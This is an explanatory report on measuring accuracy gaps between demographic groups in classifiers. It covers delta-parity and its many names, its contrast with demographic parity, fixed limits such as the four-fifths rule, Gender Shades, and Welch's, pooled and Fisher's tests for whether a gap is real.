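# Accuracy gaps between groups in classifiers: delta-parity, related metrics, and how to test whether a gap is real

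## What an accuracy gap between groups measures

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories. A bank might use one to label loan applicants as likely to repay or likely to default, and a hospital might use one to find patients whose notes suggest anxiety. Almost every classifier makes mistakes, and it may make them more often for one group than for another. If a classifier is right for 90% of the people in one group and 83% of the people in another, the accuracy gap is 7 percentage points. Researchers usually look for such gaps by disaggregated evaluation, which means computing the same performance measure separately for each group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) calls this practice ubiquitous.

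Gaps of a few points are common in real systems. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (Ive, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) studied models that screen children's clinical notes for anxiety. The models were 4% less accurate for female adolescents than for male patients, and they missed more of the girls' cases, with a 9% higher false negative rate.

In this report, delta-parity (Δ) is a classifier's accuracy in group A minus its accuracy in group B. No paper seems to define a measure by that exact name, though many use the quantity under other names. Δ is positive when the classifier is more accurate for group A, negative when it is more accurate for group B, and zero when it is equally accurate for both, a condition that researchers call accuracy parity.

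### Counting right and wrong answers

A binary classifier gives one of two answers. By convention one is called "positive", usually the outcome the classifier exists to detect, and the other "negative", regardless of which is desirable. Once the true outcomes are known, each case falls into one of four categories. True positives and true negatives are the positive and negative cases that the classifier labelled correctly. A false positive is a negative case that it labelled positive, and a false negative is a positive case that it labelled negative. The confusion matrix is the table of these four counts, and accuracy is the number of correctly labelled cases divided by the total number of cases.

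*Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) works through an invented example in which a classifier predicts who will fail on parole, so "positive" means failure.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 300 | 600 |
| False negatives | 200 | 400 |
| False positives | 200 | 200 |
| True negatives | 300 | 300 |
| All cases | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |

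The classifier is right for 600 of 1,000 women and 900 of 1,500 men, so Δ is exactly zero. Berk and colleagues call this condition overall accuracy equality, and Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, a survey of about twenty such definitions, credit them for it. In symbols, accuracy parity holds when

P(prediction = label | A) = P(prediction = label | B)

where P stands for probability and the vertical bar means "given that the person belongs to". *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) gives the same equation under the name "equal accuracy", with a medical motive: people of every race and gender might reasonably want a diagnostic tool to be equally accurate for them.

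Berk and colleagues had reservations about their own definition, overall accuracy equality. They say few people use it because it doesn't distinguish true positives from true negatives, and in many settings the two aren't equally valuable. In their parole table, 40% of the predictions that a woman will succeed on parole are wrong (200 of 500), compared with 57% for men (400 of 700). A parole board that relied on those predictions would make quite different mistakes about men and women, even though Δ is zero.

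So Δ measures one thing, the difference in how often the classifier is right. It does not record which mistakes make up the difference.

### The running example

Suppose that an auditor tests a classifier on 1,000 cases from group A and 100 cases from group B. The classifier gets 900 of the first and 83 of the second right. Then

Δ = 900/1,000 − 83/100 = 0.90 − 0.83 = 0.07

or 7 percentage points in favour of group A. Had the auditor put group B first, the same data would have given −7 points. The choice of order is arbitrary, but an audit has to state it. Virny's *Disparity Performance Dimensions*, the documentation of a software library for auditing models, subtracts the privileged group's accuracy from the disadvantaged group's, so that a negative number means worse service for the disadvantaged group.

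Some researchers ignore the sign of the gap. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to decide invented parole cases, some with the help of AI recommendations and some without. For each participant, they computed the accuracy gap between male and female candidates and the gap between black and white candidates, then took the absolute value of each so that opposite gaps wouldn't cancel. If one participant is 20 percentage points more accurate about men and another is 20 points more accurate about women, the average signed gap is zero, although both people have a large one. With more than two groups, auditors often report the highest group accuracy minus the lowest, which has no sign either. The drawback of absolute values is that chance differences don't cancel, so the average can be above zero even when no participant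 has a real gap.

### One quantity under several names

The same subtraction goes by about half a dozen names. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, lists it as "Accuracy Difference (AD)" among the bias measures in its documentation, and Virny's name for it is nearly identical. In medical work, Park, Arunachalam and colleagues (2022) call it "delta accuracy" in *Fairness in Mobile Phone–Based Mental Health Assessment Algorithms*. Daish and colleagues write ΔAccuracy. Ive and colleagues call the condition that the gap is zero "accuracy equality", and *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) calls it "accuracy parity", with the same definition as the equation above. All of these can be read as Δ, though the sign may differ.

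The DP in ΔDP stands for demographic parity, not delta-parity. Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two common versions of ΔDP. One is the difference between the groups' shares of positive predictions, and the other is the difference between their average predicted probabilities, before a cut-off turns them into yes or no. Neither uses the true labels, so neither measures an accuracy gap. Fairlearn, an open-source library, calls its version the demographic parity difference and computes it as the highest group selection rate minus the lowest, where the selection rate is the share of a group that gets a positive prediction.

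The two measures can give different results. In the parole table, Δ is zero, but the classifier predicts failure for 50% of the women and 53% of the men, so ΔDP is about 3 points. Verma and Rubin trained a standard classifier on 1,000 real German loan applications and compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women. It predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women. They judged that it failed demographic parity but passed overall accuracy equality.

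If 30% of group A and 20% of group B are truly positive, a perfect classifier has a Δ of zero and a ΔDP of 10 points. *Group Fairness Metrics* points out that no perfect classifier can satisfy demographic parity when the groups differ in their share of truly positive members. Conversely, a lender could approve exactly 20% of each group, choosing carefully in group A and at random in group B. ΔDP would then be zero, but the accuracy gap could be large.

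Han and colleagues object that the first version of ΔDP changes with the cut-off. Suppose one group has two people with scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and another has two people with scores of 0.45 and 0.65. With a cut-off of 0.5, half of each group gets a positive prediction, so the gap is zero. With a cut-off of 0.6, no one in the first group gets a positive prediction but half of the second group does, so the gap is 0.5. Accuracy is calculated from the same yes-or-no predictions, so Δ also depends on the cut-off, and an auditor who reports it should say which cut-off the classifier used.

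Other similar terms are less common but can also mislead. *Differential Parity* (2021) compares two decision-makers' decisions about the same people and tests whether the difference between them has the same distribution in every group, without measuring whether either set of decisions is correct. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto use "accuracy parity" to mean that people with the same prediction reoffend at the same rate in each group. The parole classifier above would meet one definition of "accuracy parity" and fail the other. The symbol Δ can also mislead. In *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI models that read retinal photographs, one Δ is the difference between two families of models, not between groups of patients. The only reliable way to know what a reported delta means is to find its formula.

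### The observed gap and the true gap

The 7 points in the running example are a fact about 1,100 cases. Whether they are also a fact about the classifier is a separate matter. Berk and colleagues point out that people read a confusion matrix in two ways. Some take it as a description of the data on hand. Others take it as an estimate of probabilities in a wider population, as when an analyst uses one month of arraignments to draw conclusions about a whole year. Audits nearly always need the second reading, because the classifier will go on to judge people who were not in the test. (For the same reason the test cases must be ones that the developers did not train on. A classifier tends to look better on cases it has already seen.)

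On the second reading, the observed gap is the sum of the true gap, which the auditor would find with unlimited cases, and sampling error, which depends on the cases that happened to be in the test. The auditor can observe only this sum, not either part separately.

Suppose the classifier is right for 87% of group B, and group A's accuracy is fixed at 90%, so the true gap is 3 points. In a test of 100 people from group B, the classifier would get 87 right on average, but any particular sample might include a few more or fewer hard cases. About one test in seven would give 83 or fewer right, for a measured gap of 7 points or more. About one in seven would give 91 or more right, and an auditor would report that the classifier works better for group B.

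Sampling error also makes absolute gaps hard to interpret. An absolute gap can never be negative, so chance errors don't cancel out when gaps are averaged. They raise the average, and they raise it more when there are fewer cases. An experiment by Daish and colleagues shows how much this can matter. Participants judged 8 candidates on their own, 16 with AI recommendations, and 32 with recommendations plus a chart explaining the AI's possible bias. The average absolute accuracy gap between male and female candidates fell from 24 points to 17 and then to 11, and Daish and colleagues concluded that the explanations made people fairer.

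But an unbiased participant with a 60% chance of getting each case right (about the average in the study) would show average absolute gaps of roughly 27, 19 and 14 points by chance alone with 4, 8 and 16 candidates of each sex. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the differing numbers of questions added no significant variability. Still, the drop they found looks a lot like the drop that sampling error alone would produce.

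### Standard error, p-value and confidence interval

Statisticians describe the likely size of sampling error with the standard error: how much an estimate would typically vary if someone repeated the audit on a new sample. For an accuracy it is easy to work out. Score each case 1 if the classifier got it right and 0 if it didn't. If the true accuracy is p, the variance of one such score (the average squared distance from the mean) is p × (1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of the result. When one accuracy is subtracted from another, their variances add up, because luck in either group can move the gap. The auditor doesn't know the true accuracies and puts the observed ones in their place:

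- Group A: √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000) ≈ 0.009
- Group B: √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.038
- Δ: √(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 100) ≈ 0.039

The gap is 7 points and its standard error is 3.9 points, nearly all of it from the small group. Ten times as many cases from group A would hardly reduce the standard error.

The same arithmetic shows that accuracy gaps in small published audits can be very imprecise. Park and colleagues trained models to assess mental health from the phone records of 34 men and 21 women, and found a 15.85-point difference in accuracy between the two groups. Each woman's result changes the accuracy for women by almost 5 points, and if the model is right for about 79% of people (its overall figure), the standard error of the gap is about 11 points. Park and colleagues nevertheless report a highly significant difference, presumably because they treated the 100 repeated runs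 of each model, rather than the 55 people, as the observations in their test.

In a significance test, the auditor provisionally assumes a null hypothesis, here that the true gap is zero, and checks how well the data fit it. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of observing a gap at least as large as the one in the data, in either direction. In the running example, the observed gap of 0.07 is about 1.8 standard errors from zero (0.07/0.039), which gives a p-value that is also about 0.07, by coincidence. Many researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, and this gap narrowly misses that threshold. Other standard tests, such as Welch's t-test, estimate the standard error or the tail probability somewhat differently, so when p is this close to the threshold, the choice of test can determine whether the result counts as significant.

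A p-value is calculated by assuming that the classifier treats the groups equally, so a p-value of 0.07 does not mean that there is a 7% chance that it does. A large p-value does not show that the gap is zero either, since an audit of ten people would give a large p-value for almost any classifier. Some auditors prefer not to run significance tests on small groups. *Label leakage unmasked*, an audit of autism screening models, reports its group differences only as descriptive evidence because groups such as female toddlers were so small.

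A confidence interval gives more information than a p-value. It is a range built by a procedure that contains the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. A rough 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives 7 ± 7.6 points, or −0.6 to 14.6 points. The audit is therefore compatible with a classifier that is very slightly more accurate for group B, and with one that is nearly 15 points more accurate for group A.

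## Judging a gap by its size

The simplest way to judge an accuracy gap is to compare it with a limit set in advance. The classifier in the running example has a gap of 7 percentage points, so it passes if the limit is 10 points and fails if the limit is 5. This method doesn't use the standard error or the p-value.

Some people favour this approach for practical reasons. Anyone can check the result by subtracting one group's accuracy from the other's. An auditor can compare gaps between products, or between years for the same product, without first agreeing on a statistical method. Companies also find it hard to explain away a finding that their product gets one group wrong a third of the time and another almost never. A finding of that kind did much to make gap reporting common.

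### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify a photographed face as male or female. None of the companies published accuracy figures for this feature on existing benchmarks. The benchmarks were also unbalanced. In one that the US government released, only 4.4% of the 500 people were darker-skinned women, so an error rate for that group would have been based on 22 people.

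Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations differ in skin colour. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". These are the error rates they found:

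| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(They define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would make it a share of predictions. The numbers add up only if it is the share of each group's faces that the classifier got wrong, which is one minus accuracy.)

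A company could have advertised any of these products as about 90% accurate, even though darker women were 21% of the test set and accounted for at least 61% of each classifier's errors. Buolamwini and Gebru ran no significance test, but the main finding hardly needed one. With about 270 darker women in the test, the standard error of Microsoft's 20.8-point gap is about 2.5 points.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked whether the gap arose because the African portraits were worse photographs. They looked at South Africa alone, because its portraits were consistent in quality and included many lighter and darker people. The error rates for darker women there were 24% for Microsoft, 33% for IBM and 36% for Face++, and Microsoft made no mistakes on anyone else. They concluded that image quality could not fully account for the gap. They were more cautious about attributing it to skin colour itself,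 which they thought might be a proxy for face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

*Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) found the same pattern in Amazon's and Microsoft's classifiers and in an open-source one trained for the study. All three were generally more accurate for men than for women and for white than for African-American people, and all three did worst on African-American women. The open-source classifier's gap was about as large as the ones from 2018.

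The cause is less settled. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) lists Amazon's classifier among those that do worst on dark-skinned women, but it also cites Muthukumar's conclusion that skin type itself has a minimal effect. Balanced training data doesn't seem enough to close the gap. The Pew Research Center trained gender classifiers on equal numbers of women and men, and according to *Understanding Gender and Racial Disparities in Image Recognition Models* (2021), every one was still at least somewhat more accurate for one sex. All of them would have failed a limit of zero, so anyone who judges gaps by size has to decide how large a gap to tolerate.

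### Six summaries of the same results

Two groups have one gap between them, but four groups have six, one for each pair, so an auditor who wants a single number has to choose how to summarize them. Suppose the running example also includes groups C and D and a second classifier.

| Group | Cases | Classifier 1 correct | Classifier 2 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 880 (88%) |
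| B | 100 | 83 (83%) | 80 (80%) |
| C | 400 | 352 (88%) | 348 (87%) |
| D | 500 | 460 (92%) | 440 (88%) |
| All | 2,000 | 1,795 (89.75%) | 1,748 (87.4%) |

Six summaries are common. For Classifier 1 they work out as follows:

- **Difference from a reference group.** The auditor picks one group, often the largest or the historically favoured one, and subtracts each other group's accuracy from its accuracy. With A as the reference, the gap is 7 points for B, 2 for C and −2 for D.
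- **Difference from the rest of the population.** This compares a group with everyone outside it. Groups A, C and D together have 1,712 of 1,900 cases right, or 90.1%, so the gap for B is 7.1 points.
- **Max-min gap.** The highest group accuracy minus the lowest is 92 − 83 = 9 points.
- **Ratio of lowest to highest.** This is 83/92, or 0.902.
- **Worst-group accuracy.** This is just the lowest figure, 83%.
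- **Overall minus worst-group accuracy.** This is 89.75 − 83, or about 6.8 points.

The two classifiers compare like this:

| Summary | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B | 7.0 points | 8.0 points | 1 |
| Everyone else minus B | 7.1 points | 7.8 points | 1 |
| Max-min gap | 9.0 points | 8.0 points | 2 |
| Lowest divided by highest | 0.902 | 0.909 | 2 |
| Worst-group accuracy | 83% | 80% | 1 |
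| Overall minus worst group | 6.8 points | 7.4 points | 1 |

Classifier 2 scores better than Classifier 1 on the max-min gap and the ratio, although it is less accurate for all four groups. Its gap is smaller because its accuracy falls more for D, the best-served group, than for B. An auditor who looked only at these two metrics would recommend Classifier 2.

Worst-group accuracy avoids this problem. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Alpha and Prejudice*, trace it to the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory favours the arrangement that does most for the worst-off. They also show that the gap between any two groups is at most 100% minus the worst-group accuracy, because no group's accuracy can exceed 100%. For Classifier 1 that limit is 17 points, and the largest actual gap is 9. However, worst-group accuracy doesn't compare groups, so a classifier that is right for 83% of every group scores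 the same as one that is right for 83% of one group and 100% of the others.

The same reversals occur in real audits. In the *Gender Shades* results, Face++ has a slightly smaller max-min gap than IBM (33.8 points against 34.4), but IBM has the smaller difference between overall and worst-group accuracy (22.6 against 24.5). The choice of groups matters even more. Face++ has the largest gap of the three products when the comparison is only between men and women (20.6 points), but the smallest when it is only between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people (11.8).

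Adding several measures together can hide more than any one of them. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a widely used program that predicts which hospital patients are about to get worse. For each group, the study divided the program's performance on three measures by its performance for a reference group, then added the three ratios. The program caught deteriorations in patients under 60 at only 0.56 times the rate for older patients, the reference group. But its alarms about the younger patients were right 1.56 times as often, and the third ratio was also above 1. The total therefore makes patients under 60 appear better served than older patients, even though the program missed a much larger share of their deteriorations.

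Many analysts probably report whatever their software gives them, so the defaults matter. The examples in *Group Fairness Metrics* show that Fairlearn's basic difference function returns the highest group value minus the lowest. The same guide warns that this number doesn't reveal which groups differ or how well each one fares, and it recommends looking at the full table. SageMaker Clarify, the AWS tool for checking models for bias, works with a favoured and a disfavoured group and subtracts the second accuracy from the first. For Classifier 1, Fairlearn would report 9 points, and Clarify would report 7 if A were the favoured group and B the disfavoured one. (The max-min gap also tends to grow with the number of groups, even when all the differences are due to chance.)

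Neither tool has a limit for accuracy gaps. Amazon's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* gives an example in which accuracies of 70% and 50% differ by 0.2, and it treats this difference as a sign of bias simply because it is positive. By that standard, a gap of 0.1 percentage points would also be a sign of bias.

### Where the limits come from

Fairness researchers often use two limits for gaps between groups, a difference of 0.1 (10 percentage points) and a ratio of 0.8. Neither originated as a limit for accuracy.

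In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) treats a difference below 0.1 as broadly acceptable. He describes this as common practice and calls the limit a research convention, not a legal standard. He applies it to demographic parity, not accuracy. The limit's origin is unclear, and there is no obvious reason one number should suit both a cancer test and a music recommender.

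The 0.8 limit comes from the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies included in their 1978 guidelines on how employers choose staff. Under the rule, a selection rate for one group that is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group counts as initial evidence of discrimination. For example, an employer that hires 50% of male applicants would need to hire at least 40% of female applicants to meet the rule. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* stresses that breaking the rule does not establish illegal discrimination, since a court would still look at causes and the details of the case. It also says that the rule "has no validity" outside US employment law, and that researchers who treat 0.8 as a general test of fairness are making a mistake.

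On 8 December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law, voted 2–1 to rescind the selection standards in the guidelines, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. Employers can still be liable for practices that disadvantage one group without good reason. The EEOC's summary of the plan, which the National Law Review quoted before the vote, left other agencies free to continue applying the guidelines. Researchers will probably keep using the 0.8 ratio, which never had legal force in research, and New York City's audit law for hiring software also relies on ratios of selection rates.

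The two limits can give different results on the same data. Amazon gives an example in which a model grants loans to 60% of one group and 50% of another. The difference is exactly 0.1, which is not below the 0.1 limit, but the ratio is 0.83, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Amazon leaves it to the user to decide whether such a difference is material.

### Why an accuracy ratio can look harmless

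A ratio makes sense for hiring because selection rates are often low. If an employer hires 10% of the men who apply and 7% of the women, the difference is only 3 points, but the ratio is 0.7, which means a woman's chance of getting the job is 30% lower than a man's.

When accuracies are high, as they usually are, their ratio can hide a large difference in error rates. Suppose a classifier is right for 99% of one group and 95% of another. The ratio is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which looks close to equal. But the error rates are 1% and 5%, so people in the second group get a wrong answer five times as often. The classifier would still pass the four-fifths rule if the second group's accuracy fell to 79.2%, even though that group's error rate would then be about 21 times the first group's.

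The Microsoft classifier in *Gender Shades* shows how lenient a four-fifths test of accuracy is. It misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. Its accuracy ratio was 0.792, so it would have failed the test, but two or three more correct answers would have been enough to pass.

Researchers do carry the rule over to measures of correctness. Goodman‐Meza, Martinello and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs*, used AI language models to find people who inject drugs in the discharge summaries of 859 patients at a Sydney hospital. They treated any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as acceptable. When the best model labelled a patient as not injecting drugs, it was right for 90.9% of Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander patients and 96.7% of non-Indigenous patients. The ratio is 0.94, a comfortable pass. The error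 rates are 9.1% and 3.3%, so a "no" was wrong almost three times as often for the first group. (That result rests on only 4 wrong answers out of 44, and injecting was much more common in the first group, which makes any "no" riskier.)

Error ratios become unstable when one group's error rate is close to zero. In *Gender Shades*, IBM's error rate was more than 100 times as high for darker women as for lighter men, but the 0.3% rate for lighter men came from a single error among about 385 people. A second error in that group would have halved the ratio but barely changed the gap in percentage points. The safest course is to publish each group's accuracy, so that readers can calculate the difference and either ratio.

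### Ten cases or ten thousand

The main objection to fixed limits is that they are the same for a test of 10 people as for a test of 10,000. Sampling error can distort the measured gap even with 100 people from group B, and with 10 it can hide a very large one. Suppose a classifier is right for 90% of group A but only 75% of group B. If an auditor tests 10 people from group B, the classifier will get 9 or 10 right about one time in four, and the auditor will see no gap or one in favour of group B. With 10,000 people, that mistake would be practically impossible.

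Published audits apply limits to groups nearly this small. Goodman‐Meza and colleagues found that their model identified 88% of drug injectors under 52 but only 54% of those aged 52 or over, a ratio of 0.61, which they reported as below the fairness threshold. The model found 15 of the 28 injectors in the older group, and the ratio would have passed if it had found 20. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.38 to 0.81, which includes values on both sides of the limit. In the hospital study by Byrd and colleagues, the lowest sensitivity ratio for any racial group was 0.64, for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, and was based on 33 deteriorations. They ran no formal tests and called the group differences exploratory.

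Small groups can also mislead people who are trying to close a gap. Narla tested a standard remedy, setting a separate cut-off for each group, on data from lending, criminal justice, education and health care. It reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 0.2. It appeared to fail in the other five, but each of those results reversed when Narla either required a minimum group size or set the cut-offs on separate data.

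Defenders of limits can reply that when a sample is small, researchers should collect more data or mark the result as provisional, and still ask how large a gap has to be before it matters. A p-value doesn't measure whether a gap is large enough to matter. If a classifier is right for 90.0% of a million people in one group and 89.8% of a million in another, the gap is nearly five standard errors from zero, which is highly significant, but it amounts to two extra mistakes per thousand people. More data can't settle whether that is tolerable, because the answer depends on how much harm a mistake does.

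The reply is a good argument for having a limit, but not for any particular limit. Someone still has to explain why 10 points, or 2, is right for a given use, and the usual figures come without such an explanation. The reply also doesn't justify comparing an estimate with the limit while ignoring the estimate's uncertainty. According to Narla, Clarify can already account for that uncertainty when it monitors a model in use, by raising an alert when the confidence interval for a bias measure, not just the estimate, falls outside the range the user allows.

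## Testing a gap with Welch's t-test and its alternatives

A gap can come from an unlucky sample, so its size alone can mislead. A stricter view is that a gap counts only if chance is an unlikely explanation for it. On this view, we would judge the 7-point gap in the running example by its p-value.

In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues at LinkedIn (2020) argue that anyone who measures a model on web-scale data will see differences of many sizes from noise alone. They ask how strong the evidence is that a model is unfair by whatever measure the auditor has chosen, and take no position on which definition of fairness is right. In one experiment, they trained models to predict reoffending and income, and compared the models' errors for men and women at many cut-offs. They counted a difference as unfair only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of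 the differences that chance would produce.

This kind of test helps developers avoid reacting to gaps caused by chance, but it protects small groups less well because their results are seldom significant. The result also depends on which test the auditor runs. In the running example, one standard test gives a p-value of 0.075 and another gives 0.03.

### Welch's test on right and wrong answers

A t-test compares two averages. Student's t-test, the classic version, assumes that the scores in the two groups are equally spread out. Welch (1938), in *The significance of the difference between two means*, warned that Student's test can mislead when they aren't, and that a similar test with a separate variance estimate for each group is less liable to bias. The problem is worst when the smaller group is the more variable one. Student's test pools all the scores into one variance estimate, which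 the larger group dominates, so the standard error comes out too small and the test too often finds a difference when there is none.

Accuracy is the average of scores that are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an auditor can run Welch's test directly on those scores. The first step is to calculate each group's sample variance, which is the sum of the squared distances from the group's mean, divided by n − 1. Dividing by n tends to slightly underestimate the variance, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true mean. In group A, the mean is 0.9, so each of the 900 right answers is 0.1 above it and each of the 100 wrong answers is 0.9 below it.

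- Group A: (900 × 0.1² + 100 × 0.9²) / 999 = 90 / 999 ≈ 0.0901
- Group B: (83 × 0.17² + 17 × 0.83²) / 99 = 14.11 / 99 ≈ 0.1425

With these variances, the standard error of the gap, calculated as before, is

√(0.0901 / 1,000 + 0.1425 / 100) ≈ 0.0389

The t statistic is the gap divided by its standard error, 0.07 / 0.0389, or about 1.80.

If the auditor knew the true variances, t would follow the normal curve when there is no gap. But the auditor has only estimates, which vary from sample to sample, and as a result t lands far from zero more often than the normal curve predicts. The t-distribution allows for this with thicker tails. A number called the degrees of freedom sets their thickness: the fewer degrees of freedom, the thicker the tails. Student's test simply uses the total number of cases minus two, here 1,098. With separate variances the right number is harder to find. Welch worked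 out an exact solution, in the form of a series, in *The Generalization of Students Problem When Several Different Population Variances Are Involved* (1947). In practice, statisticians use an approximation:

degrees of freedom ≈ (a + b)² / (a² / (n_A − 1) + b² / (n_B − 1))

Here a is group A's variance divided by its size (0.0000901) and b is the same for group B (0.0014253). The formula gives about 112 degrees of freedom, close to the 99 that group B would have alone, because group B contributes 94% of the variance of the gap. With t = 1.80, the two-sided p-value is about 0.075, so the auditor can't rule out chance by the usual 0.05 standard.

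According to *Welch Satterthwaite* (2013), this approximation has lasted because it works well for many combinations of variances and sample sizes, and R uses it by default. *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch's t-test Instead of Student's t-test* (Delacre, Lakens and Leys, 2017) recommends the same default on the grounds that two groups of people seldom have equal variances, and that checking for equal variances before choosing a test often fails to give the right answer. Welch's test controls false alarms better than Student's when the variances differ and performs nearly as well when they don't.

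### The pooled z-test on the same data

Introductory textbooks usually compare two proportions with a pooled z-test. It takes the null hypothesis literally. If the classifier is equally accurate for everyone, there is only one accuracy to estimate, and the best estimate uses all the cases: 983 right out of 1,100, or 89.4%. The variance of a single score is then 0.894 × 0.106 ≈ 0.095 in both groups, and the standard error of the gap is

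√(0.095 × (1 / 1,000 + 1 / 100)) ≈ 0.0323

Dividing 0.07 by this gives z ≈ 2.16 and a p-value of about 0.03. Student's t-test, which also pools, gives almost the same result (t ≈ 2.17, p ≈ 0.03). The gap is significant under both of these tests but not under Welch's.

The disagreement comes entirely from group B. Welch's test uses B's own variance of 0.1425, but the pooled test uses 0.095, which is close to group A's variance because A supplies ten of every eleven cases. This looks like the mistake Welch warned about, in which the pooled estimate understates the variance of a small, more variable group.

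Student's t-test pools the two groups' variances, which is correct if they are equal. When each answer is scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the variance is p × (1 − p), where p is the accuracy, so groups with equal accuracy also have equal variances. Pooling is therefore correct whenever the null hypothesis of no gap is true. For most other data it would be a mistake, because groups with equal means can have different variances. For example, two groups of patients can have the same average blood pressure although one group's readings are much more spread out. Delacre and colleagues' main reason for preferring Welch's test therefore doesn't apply to accuracy gaps.

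(Once the auditor stops assuming that there is no gap, for instance to put a confidence interval around it, the variances can differ again and separate estimates are the right choice.)

Welch's test also has a weakness on such data. Suppose the classifier is right for exactly 90% of both populations, and many auditors each test it on 1,000 people from A and 100 from B. At the 0.05 threshold, 5% of the auditors should get a false alarm. With Welch's test about 6% do, and in roughly five out of six of these false alarms the classifier appears more accurate for the smaller group. The pooled test gives false alarms close to 5% of the time, and they are split more evenly between the two directions.

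The lopsidedness arises because group B's accuracy and estimated variance both depend on the same few wrong answers. A lucky sample has fewer wrong answers, which raises B's accuracy and lowers its estimated variance, so the test divides a gap produced by chance by a standard error that is too small. An unlucky sample has the opposite effect and makes the test too conservative. Group B did badly in the running example, which helps explain why Welch's p-value is so much higher than the others.

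Curtis (2024) found the same problem in a search for genes associated with psoriasis. Welch's test produced too many false positives and some extremely low p-values when the data were skewed counts and the groups were of unequal size. Student's test did much better, and a test based on logistic regression did better still. The error scores of an accurate classifier resemble these counts, with many zeros and a few ones. In a message to an R mailing list, *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's* (2024), Curtis suggested that users consider switching off this default.

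*Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test instead of Student's t-test* (2025), a reply to Delacre and colleagues, reached a similar result by simulation. Welch's test kept its false alarm rate near 5% when the scores followed a normal distribution, even with unequal group sizes and spreads. It gave too many false alarms when the scores were skewed and the groups unequal. The reply also argues that equal means with unequal variances are implausible in real data. They are impossible for accuracy, because the mean of a score that is either 0 or 1 determines its variance.

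D'Agostino, Chase and Belanger (1988), in *The Appropriateness of Some Common Procedures*, found that two pooled tests, the ordinary two-sample t-test and the chi-square test, usually had false alarm rates close to or below the stated level on yes-or-no data, even in small samples. People sometimes cite such results to justify running "a t-test" on accuracy scores, but the results are for Student's version, and the auditor's software may run Welch's.

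### When the small group has no errors

Welch's test fails when a small group has a perfect score. Suppose the classifier still gets 900 of 1,000 right in group A, but the auditor has only 10 people from group B, and the classifier gets all 10 right. Every score in group B is 1, so the group's estimated variance is zero and the standard error of the gap, about 0.0095, comes from group A alone. The 10-point gap in favour of group B then gives t ≈ 10.5, with a p-value far below one in a billion.

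Ten people are too few to justify that much confidence. If the classifier is right for 90% of group B, it will still get 10 out of 10 about 35% of the time (0.9^10). But a perfect score has zero sample variance, so the test is calculated as if the classifier were right for everyone in group B. If the classifier had got one of the ten wrong, group B alone would have contributed a standard error of 10 points, and t would have been zero.

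The pooled z-test is much less bad here because it also uses group A's data to estimate the variance. It gives z ≈ 1.05 and a p-value of 0.29. But it still relies on the normal curve, which describes ten right-or-wrong answers poorly. Runestone Academy's *Choice of Procedures for Comparing Two Proportions* uses a common rule of thumb, which is to run a z-test only if each group has at least 5 successes and 5 failures. The original running example passes, with 17 wrong answers in group B. More accurate classifiers need larger groups to pass, and one that is right 99% of the time would need about 500 people in each group.

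### Fisher's exact test and the chi-square test

Fisher's exact test does not estimate variances. In the running example, the classifier gets 983 of the 1,100 cases right and 117 wrong. If it is equally accurate on both groups, group B's 100 cases are like a random draw from all 1,100. Such a draw contains 10.6 errors on average, and group B has 17.

Counting gives the exact probability of each possible hand. The probability of 17 or more wrong cards is 2.8%. In the other tail, hands with 4 or fewer wrong cards are at least as improbable as the one group B got, and they add 1.2%, so the two-sided p-value is 0.040. For the group of ten with a perfect score, the same method gives a sensible p-value of 0.61.

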